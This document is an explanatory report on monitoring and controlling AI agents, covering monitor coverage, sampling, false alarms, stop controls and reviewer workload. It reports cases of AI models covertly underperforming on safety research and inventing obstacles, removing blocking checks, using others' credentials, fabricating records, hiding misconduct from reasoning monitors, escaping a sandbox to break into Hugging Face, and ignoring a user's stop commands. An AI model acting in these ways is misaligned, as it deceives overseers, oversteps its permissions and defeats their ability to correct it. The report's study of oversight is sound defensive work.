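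The shared record has to be up to date. If the total is €13,500 and two agents each propose a €4,500 payment at the same time, both checks may calculate a new total of €18,000 and approve the payments. The company would then have paid €22,500. Kaptein and colleagues accept a short delay in updating the record for most rules, but note that the most sensitive ones may need strict consistency. In this example, the software could reserve the money as soon as it approves the first payment.

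Rules can also interfere with one another. The framework combines them with the formula

*v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)*

which gives the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65. A company that keeps adding cautious rules may end up blocking useful work that no single rule would have stopped.

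The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. Its current scores are ratings of severity, not measured probabilities. The method also depends on how a step is defined. If an agent writes a script that makes 100 payments and runs it as one step, the rule may count only one action.

A harder problem is knowing what to count. The professor could easily set an alert for any week in which her agent declines more than half of students' requests, but she would first have to realise that students are losing out.

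### Judging a path without a fixed limit

Some researchers try to estimate where a path is heading before it reaches a limit. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks what data an agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It treats these as the state of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. It uses those chances to calculate the probability that the agent will eventually commit a violation. Suppose an agent that has read confidential data has a 10% chance at each step of leaking it, a 20% chance of finishing safely and a 70% chance of staying in the same state. The chance of an eventual leak is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or one in three, although the risk at the next step is one in ten.

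A language model can also read the agent's session so far and decide at each step whether to intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 simulated sessions that all led to harm. The right time to stop an agent was after the first sign of risk but before the step that made the harm irreversible. GPT-4o, which did best, stopped the agent in that window and identified the type of risk in 41% of sessions. It stopped too early in 31% and too late in less than 1%. Newer models may have better timing, but these results suggest that monitors looking for a build-up of risk tend to intervene before there is any evidence of it.

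Stopping an agent early can block legitimate work. In an example from *StepSafe* (2026), an agent handles personal data in the first steps of preparing a report that it has permission to write. An alarm at that point would interrupt the report, but an alarm would be justified if the agent later sent the same data to an outsider.

### Whether software suits small units and people suit large ones

A common proposal is to have software check individual actions while people judge plans and results. Users' behaviour gives this some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Developers interviewed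 by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent's steps live, though they mostly gave their agents small tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, but leaves future studies to test whether this improves decisions.

All of this evidence concerns what people prefer and where they object, not where they judge well. Users may reject more plans because plans involve more matters of taste, or because changing a plan is easy.

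Software already judges large units of behaviour. OpenAI's newer monitor reads whole sessions, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier one that reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Jiao and Anderson (2026) found in *Agent Safety From Within* that safety models contain more information about a session than their verdicts show. The best open model they tested scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, while a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity scored 80.7.

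People sometimes need to judge very small units. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues approved "every single line" of an agent's code, because other teams relied on his knowing exactly how it worked. Someone deciding whether to turn away a student who sounds distressed has to judge one email, and cannot settle the matter from a count of declined meetings. Kaptein and colleagues think that a person who approves a single action can use judgement that no rule can replicate, provided they see the path that led to it.

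It is better to divide the work between software and people by whether anyone can state in advance what counts as a failure. Xu also tested leaks that were visible in the record, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Nine models' average score on these rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The models and the unit were the same in both tests. Software can apply a clear standard to one payment or to a month of them, but people have to decide cases where the standard is missing or in dispute, whatever the size of the unit.

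Even then, a person who judges a large unit rarely sees the behaviour itself. The payment agents make 1,000 calls an hour, or 160,000 in a working month of 160 hours, so the manager reads a software-generated summary. A summary grouped by supplier would show that one supplier has received €22,500, but a summary grouped by agent could spread the five payments behind that total across five rows, where none would stand out.

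## Coverage: how much of the behaviour is checked

Action coverage is the share of an agent's actions that a check reaches, and failure coverage is the share of the possible kinds of failure that it can recognise. A check can fall short on either. A monitor that reads all 1,000 calls the payment agents make in an hour has complete action coverage, but if its policy describes forged invoices and leaves out duplicate ones, it will let every duplicate through.

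A company can measure action coverage by comparing the calls its agents made with the calls its monitor read. Failure coverage is harder to measure because nobody can list every way an agent might fail. A team can test a monitor only on failures someone has already seen or imagined. Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents separates the two measurements. The Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI reports in *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) that the company proposes to measure how much its monitoring covers, how well it detects problems and how long the response takes.

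### Failures that a monitor does not recognise

Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to allow actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions never reach the classifier, including file searches and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. The classifier checks other actions against more than twenty default rules, which prohibit such things as destroying or leaking data, disabling logs and skipping a required review. It would not catch an arithmetic mistake in the project's own code, because the edit skips the classifier and the rules don't cover arithmetic.

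The classifier also sees only part of the record, because Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent's arguments or hostile text in a file from swaying the verdict, but it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. A payment monitor built the same way could read every transfer and still be unable to tell whether the agent copied an account number from an invoice or invented it.

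OpenAI found a larger gap after researchers noticed in August 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing poor work on some safety research. The model added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its findings in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that in most of these sessions its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

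To measure the problem, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

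IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures that show why monitors had so little evidence to use. The gap fell from six percentage points to five when OpenAI removed the sessions in which the model openly refused, and to 4.7 when it also removed those in which the model's written reasoning revealed a decision to hold back. It nearly closed, to 0.75 points, only when OpenAI removed every session whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Monitoring for a stated decision to do less would therefore have missed most of the effect. Flagging every ethical doubt would have caught more, but such doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning records from OpenAI's everyday safety work, and many of those sessions were presumably fine.

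OpenAI found no evidence that the model was underperforming as part of a strategy, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Whatever the motive, the case matters for coverage because a monitor that looks for forbidden actions does not detect work left undone. As with Xu's privacy leaks, the difference became clear only when someone compared two runs. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI had already acknowledged in Astra's system card, the safety document it published with the model, that it would probably not catch the model if it secretly held back.

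### Looking for unknown failures

Few alarms can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses their misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its measurements depend on the tasks that models happen to receive and on the failures its monitors can detect. Safeguards that block actions add to the uncertainty, because nobody learns what the model would have done next.

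OpenAI therefore also uses "auditor agents", AI agents that try to provoke failures in a model. They change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. The company turns findings like these into fixed tests for later models.

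Users can reveal failures too, as the researchers who worked with Astra did. OpenAI described a method on its alignment blog in which a model reads real conversations and looks for signs in the user's reactions that something went wrong, even if the user hasn't noticed it. This could catch failures that no policy describes, but only if the user reacts. It would not help with a forged invoice that looks genuine to everyone who sees it. An auditor agent may also share blind spots with the models it tests.

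Failure coverage can also shrink during training. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has seen models learn to hide misconduct there when they were penalised for revealing it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags the model, so that training doesn't reward it for hiding its reasoning.

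### What a random sample finds

Checking a random sample is cheaper than checking everything, and a person who reads the sample may notice a problem that no policy describes. Suppose a reviewer checks a share *s* of the payment agents' calls, and *k* of all the calls are harmful. Each harmful call has a chance of 1 − *s* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

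*1 − (1 − s)ᵏ*

| Share of calls reviewed | 1 harmful call | 10 harmful calls | 100 harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A 1% sample is therefore reasonable for finding recurring faults but poor for finding rare ones. The company would have to review about 26% of all calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten harmful calls. Even then, it would probably find only two or three of the ten.

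Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed 0.2% of one part of its traffic, a sample as small as the one in the first row, and that this part included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real outside systems. At that rate, the traffic would have to contain about 350 harmful records for the sample to have an even chance of including one.

The formula assumes that the reviewer selects each call independently. If the company samples whole sessions instead, and one faulty session contains all 100 harmful calls, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful call in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share *d* of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes

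*1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ*

If a reviewer checks a 1% sample and recognises 83% of the harmful calls in it (*d* = 0.83), the chance of finding at least one of 100 harmful calls is 57%, compared with 63% for a reviewer who recognises them all. If the reviewer can't recognise a kind of failure at all, *d* is 0 and they won't find it even if they read every call.

A random sample with no failures can still leave many failures undetected. If a reviewer checks 1,000 random calls and finds none harmful, as many as 0.3% of all calls could still be harmful, or 300 in every 100,000. At that rate, about one in 20 samples of this size would contain no harmful calls.

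A company can do much better by choosing what to review. If 0.8% of its agents' calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, 100,000 calls include 800 irreversible ones. Reviewing all 800 takes less work than reviewing a 1% sample, and it covers every harmful call that is irreversible, provided that software labels those calls correctly. Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher. But a company that reviews only the calls it considers risky will never learn that it misjudged the others, so it should also sample from the rest. OpenAI does this, according to NDTV Profit. Lightweight classifiers first screen some of the activity, and the company sends a random 5% of what they clear to the next layer of review.

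### Why most alarms are false

If software can check every tool call, the company doesn't need to sample, but it has to deal with false alarms. Anthropic's classifier decides whether to block an action based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real calls by its own employees' coding agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and let through 17% of the harmful ones.

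Suppose a payment monitor has the same error rates, and 10 of the agents' next 100,000 calls are harmful. The agents make that many calls in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. In that time, the monitor raises about 400 false alarms (0.4% of the 99,990 harmless calls) and catches about eight of the 10 harmful calls (83%).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 8 | 2 | 10 |
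| Harmless calls | 400 | 99,590 | 99,990 |
| Total | 408 | 99,592 | 100,000 |

Only eight of the 408 alarms, or about 2%, are real. The monitor is reasonably accurate, but harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless calls produces far more false alarms than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If 1,000 of the 100,000 calls were harmful, the same monitor would raise 830 true alarms and about 396 false ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be real.

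The alarms are still useful. About one in 50 calls that raise an alarm is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all calls. A reviewer who investigates all 408 alarms will find eight harmful calls, but would probably find none in a random sample of 1,000 calls. For half of the alarms to be real, though, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, one fiftieth of its present level.

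False alarms can reduce coverage, because people limit the alerts they receive. Diario TI's article *OpenAI* reports that false alarms prevent the company from keeping staff alerts on around the clock for every kind of work. True alarms also vary in seriousness. Google DeepMind had a prototype review about a million tasks by coding agents and concluded that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent.

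These calculations use error rates from coding agents, so a payment monitor could do better or worse. The 17% also covers only failures that people had noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. If the payment agents were making a kind of mistake that nobody had noticed, those calls would be among the 99,590 that the table counts as harmless.

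### Work that nobody monitored

Some of the most serious gaps have been in action coverage, where a monitor existed but was not running. In July 2026, agents using an internal OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident began during cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's earlier monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). That monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward and may use tools, when the red-teaming began.

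OpenAI has since closed much of this gap. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded system, which monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where they can run tools. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

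In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the new monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. The replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from wider coverage and how much from better monitors, and OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened. A live case in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under the old arrangement, a training run like that might have had no monitor.

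### Costs, divided records and privacy

An action has to be recorded before anyone can check it. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, the records become too expensive to keep and process. They point out that network engineers faced the same problem and began logging only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for spotting unusual volumes of traffic but less well for accountability, because if the bank never recorded the call that rejected a client, nobody can reconstruct it when the client complains.

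Monitoring takes much more computation when the monitor has to take earlier steps into account. Suppose a payment agent makes 160 calls in a day, and each call adds 500 tokens (word fragments) to the record. A monitor that reads each call once, on its own, reads 80,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the day's record so far at every call reads 6.4 million, about 80 times as many. Developers can reduce the computation by storing the processed text and reusing it, or by checking less often.

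Companies can also save money by using a smaller model as the monitor, but it may catch fewer failures. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna, although it had tuned the instructions for Sol. A company with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between checking every action with a weak monitor and checking some actions with a strong one. Layered systems like Anthropic's constitutional classifiers partly avoid this choice by using a cheap check to select suspicious cases for an expensive one. The expensive check never examines a failure that the cheap one misses, so the saving depends on how well the cheap check flags failures.

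Paying for more monitoring does not help when another organisation holds the records. For a single wrong payment, the payments company has the tool call, the model's developer may have the reasoning behind it, the bank knows where the money went, and only the supplier can say which account was right. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for the risks of agents as similarly spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared record format that would list the model, the tools it called and the data it accessed. This would make the records easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

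Some limits on coverage are deliberate and follow from privacy commitments. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some outside customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers, as it does internally. The software can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Some customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. In those cases the customer may be the only one able to investigate, and a small company without a security team may not investigate.

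### When monitoring is itself a harm

Monitoring agents closely also means monitoring the people who work with them. One objection to total coverage is that it is certain to harm many people, while the harm it is meant to prevent is uncertain and would affect only a few. A complete record of a coding agent's sessions includes everything its user typed, including false starts and questions they might be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and a manager could use it to rank employees. An assistant's record may include what users told it about their health or their marriages, and the professor's Secretary Agent handles messages from students who never agreed to use it. People who expect someone to read all this may stop asking for help, even if nobody misuses the records.

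A monitor that watches only the agent is largely sufficient for payments, since a rule about amounts and accounts can be applied without the conversation that led to them. It is less adequate in general, because what a user asked for often determines whether an action is acceptable. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that received the tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions of the versions tested, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Leaving out the user's messages protects their privacy but causes more interruptions.

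Another reply is that software can read the records, so that people see only the flagged cases. This reduces the intrusion. In the payments example, reviewers would open about 400 harmless records, compared with 1,000 in a 1% random sample. But because most alarms are false, nearly everyone whose record a reviewer opens will have been involved in nothing wrong. Some people also object to the company collecting the records at all, because it could later use them for something else.

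Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to build privacy protections into the records from the start, with rules for what they log, who can see it and how long they keep it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires companies to limit personal data to what a stated purpose needs. Such rules answer much of the objection if someone enforces them. If a manager can change the access settings, an employee has little reason to rely on a promise that the manager won't look at the logs.

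A lack of monitoring can also harm the same people. In the Meta incident, faster detection would have protected the users whose data employees could see. That is a good reason to monitor agents that can reach sensitive data, but it doesn't justify recording everything every agent does. A company can often reduce the need for monitoring by giving an agent less access, since an agent that can't open the payroll account can't leak its contents. The conflict between monitoring and privacy is hardest to avoid with an assistant that people use to discuss their health, because the private conversation is the behaviour that needs checking.

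## Intervention capacity: who can stop or undo an action, and how often

An overseer who notices a bad payment in time can still fail to stop it. The employee on duty may need a manager's permission to hold it, the cancel button may not work, or 40 other cases may be ahead of it in the queue. Intervention capacity therefore has three parts: the authority to intervene, working technical controls, and the number of cases an overseer can handle. More of one part can't make up for a lack of another, so adding reviewers won't stop any payments if the cancel button is broken.

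### What an overseer needs in order to act

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, judge oversight by whether it reduces risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
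- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer has causal power only with both the authority to intervene and a working means of doing so. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", which only appear to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that malfunctions or actions that are ignored by default in the workplace. The power needed depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the ranking.

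An overseer can have the power to reject an agent's work and still not know when to use it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society study of a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. By chance the result fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. The researchers could have rejected the analysis at any time, but they had no reason to until they examined how the agent had produced it.

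Getting that knowledge takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read it.

Intentions can also conflict with the job. An employee whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason to let doubtful payments through. Sterz and colleagues raise the possibility that even a duty to explain each override could backfire, because someone who can't put a suspicion into words may let the payment go. A company could reduce the risk by also asking for reasons for some approvals, so that approving a payment is not always the easier choice.

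### Six ways to intervene

The table lists the main means of intervention, roughly from mild to severe.

| Means | Can software do it alone? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person or the agent | Yes | Nothing changes unless someone acts on the warning |
| Block one action | Yes, if the action passes through a gate | The agent may reach the same result another way |
| Pause the agent | Yes | Other agents carry on, and someone has to decide when to resume |
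| Undo the action | Sometimes, if a backup exists | Nobody can take back information that others have read, and a payee may refuse to return money |
| Withdraw permissions | Yes | A task that is already running may continue |
| Shut the agent down | Yes | Subagents may keep running, and work may be left half finished |

A false alarm does more harm when the response is more severe. With Anthropic's error rates, the payment monitor raises about four alarms for every hour the agents work, nearly all of them false. Blocking four calls an hour does little damage, but if every alarm shut down all 50 agents for 15 minutes, the agents would lose about half their working time. Software can therefore block or pause on weak evidence, while a shutdown should usually need stronger evidence or a person's decision. The exception is a fault that spreads quickly, such as corrupted supplier records, because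 waiting for a person could do more damage than an unnecessary halt.

To undo an action, someone must have kept a backup, and the overseer must be able to check it without relying on the agent. Replit's agent wrongly reported that a deleted database could not be recovered, and a user who believed it would have given up on a remedy that worked. Recovery can also be slow. Huang describes a 13-hour outage that resulted when an Amazon coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment.

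Withdrawing an agent's permissions halfway through a task has no effect if the system checks them only when the task begins, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The change therefore has to interrupt agents that are already working. The report also recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of a shared login, which makes actions easier to trace and lets a company with 50 payment agents cut off one without cutting off the others.

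Shutting down an agent may leave its subagents running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass the shutdown signal to every subagent it has started, and that each subagent stop by itself after a time limit in case the signal gets lost. Even a complete shutdown can cause problems. For example, if an agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the next agent may pay it again.

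### An agent that ignored its owner

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, could not stop an agent that was deleting her personal email. The agent ran on a Mac mini and used OpenClaw, the same open-source system as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Yue had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison, 2026), the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

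According to Willison's description of her screenshots, she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and she ran to the computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as saying the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. By then it had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. She may have been able to restore many of them, since mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

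OpenClaw already had a built-in stop command, a plain "stop", which readers told Yue about afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her messages were apparently not on the list of phrases the software recognised. A test version released within days added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), and OpenClaw's *FAQ* now includes all three of her commands. By default, the software passes any other message to the model at its next step, as guidance for the work in progress. It probably handled hers this way, so the model could continue despite them.

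Yue met most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. She owned the account, could see what was happening and wanted it to stop. But her phone gave her only a pseudo-option, and she had the causal power to stop the agent only from another room.

A longer list of phrases makes the same failure less likely, but a frightened person may type something that isn't on it. A stop button that acts on the software without going through the conversation would be more dependable. Some of OpenClaw's controls still depend on the agent's cooperation. For example, the FAQ tells users to ask the agent to run the command that kills a background process it has started.

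After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, which would survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. The model could still disregard the rule. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A company can test for this kind of weakness in advance by pressing every stop control while its agents are busy, from every device that staff would use, and timing how long the tool calls continue.

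### How many cases reviewers can handle

Suppose a monitor escalates 10% of the payment agents' 1,000 hourly calls to people, and each case takes two minutes to review. That is 200 minutes of work every hour, enough for 3.3 reviewers. Three reviewers can handle only 90 cases an hour, so the backlog would grow by ten an hour and reach 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. Four reviewers can handle 120 and would be busy 83% of the time.

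If a manager fills the other 17% of the reviewers' time with ordinary cases, backlogs take longer to clear. Suppose 20 extra cases arrive at once because a large supplier has changed its invoice format. With 100 ordinary cases an hour, the four reviewers have room for 20 more and catch up in an hour. With 114, they have room for only six more and need over three hours.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly around its average, then

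*average wait = average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)*

where *ρ* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. As *ρ* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A reviewer who takes two minutes per case keeps the average case waiting two minutes when busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 99%.

Four reviewers who share one queue do better, because each case goes to whoever is free first. The waits still rise steeply near full load:

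| Cases escalated per hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 59 minutes |

Increasing the load from 100 to 119 cases an hour makes the average wait about 30 times as long. These are long-run averages, so the wait on any one day near full load could be much shorter or longer. At 100 cases an hour, a fifth reviewer would cut the average wait from two minutes to less than half a minute.

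If a gate holds each escalated call, the agent waits and makes no new calls. This keeps the queue from growing indefinitely, but only because less work gets done. If the monitor just raises an alarm, the agents keep working and adding cases to the queue.

The two-minute average may also be too low. If one case in ten takes half an hour, because the reviewer has to phone the supplier or read a long log, the average rises to 4.8 minutes. The same 100 cases would then keep eight reviewers busy with no time for breaks. Reducing escalations can help more than hiring reviewers. The monitor with Anthropic's error rates would send people only about four cases an hour, so one person could spend ten minutes on each and still have a third of the hour free.

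### Whether more escalation is safer

Hiring more reviewers can keep the queue short, but a reviewer who sees case after case may judge each one less carefully. Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised destructive commands or harmless ones that looked alarming. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the others went to a reviewer.

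The reviewer was a formula:

*reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Here *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far and *C* is the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each case, reaching 60% at the 45th case and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

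Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard had allowed them or the reviewer had missed them:

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

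A guard that escalates less than the safest share allows more dangerous actions by itself, while one that escalates more tires the reviewer with extra harmless cases, and the reviewer then misses dangerous ones. In a separate calculation that ignored fatigue and weighted a missed forbidden action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

No real reviewers took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people tired in this way, as Turan makes clear. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they may recover after a break, which the formula does not allow for.

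Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as forbidden or in need of approval, so a good guard would escalate about two thirds of them. The 64% to 72% range is therefore not a target for other systems either. A company whose calls are nearly all harmless would presumably do best escalating a much smaller share. If reviewers do tire, an unnecessary escalation not only takes two minutes of their time but also makes them more likely to miss something dangerous later.

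### Limiting the load and testing the reviewers

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum number of cases per reviewer in a given period, set for each level of risk. When escalations exceed this limit, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers keep up by rushing. If escalations rose to 150 an hour, four reviewers could keep up only by cutting their time per case from two minutes to 96 seconds, and the queue would still look normal. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they override the agent, as well as how long cases wait.

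The right limit depends on the work, and a company can look for it by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing that count with the number caught when reviewers have enough time. Suppose the payments company plants 20 forged invoices, and its reviewers catch 18 with ample time but only 12 on a normal day. Workload would then seem to explain six of the eight misses on the normal day, while the other two may call for better information or training. With only 20 cases, though, catching 12 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the company would have to repeat the test.

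Planted errors have other limits. They test reviewers only on failures that someone has thought of, they take up reviewers' time, and the company has to make sure that approving one doesn't send real money. But they also give reviewers practice at spotting failures, which matters when only eight of 408 alarms are real. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so they keep the skills needed to judge the agents' work.

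Reviewers need enough time and authority, as well as a limit on how much they review. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give them dedicated hours, training and staff instead of adding reviews to a full workload. They also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Without these powers, a reviewer may be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

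Their laboratory fieldwork supports the call for time and expertise, though it did not test any particular staffing level. It also shows how an expert can make a check faster. In one task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks, so a glance could reveal an error. But some errors leave the plot looking normal. For example, every label can shift by one video frame when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The payments company could similarly show each new account number beside the one it last used for that supplier. Reviewers would spot a changed account in seconds, but the comparison would not reveal a duplicate invoice.

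Someone with the authority to stop the agents also has to be available whenever they are working. If only the finance director can stop the payment agents, nobody can stop them while the director is asleep. The company could let any employee on duty pause all the agents and require a manager's approval to restart them. The company might lose a night's work to a mistaken pause, but it can pay most suppliers the next morning.

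## How accurately people and automated monitors judge the same actions

Timing, resolution, coverage and intervention capacity describe an overseer's chance to prevent harm, but whether overseers use that chance depends on how accurately they judge the action. For example, an employee can open a forged invoice hours before the money leaves, with full authority to hold the payment and no other cases waiting, and still approve it because it looks genuine.

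The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that an overseer flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the overseer lets through. An overseer can reduce one rate to zero by flagging everything or nothing, so a fair comparison between a person and a monitor needs both rates, preferably for the same actions. Coding agents come closest to allowing this comparison, because a developer can have a user and a classifier judge the same command.

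### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic describes how Claude Code's auto mode handles each action:

1. Read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier, as do actions for which the user has set a narrow permission, such as running a code formatter. Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip it too.
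2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.
4. If the verdict is to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block.
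5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. If the agent is running without a user present, the software ends the process.

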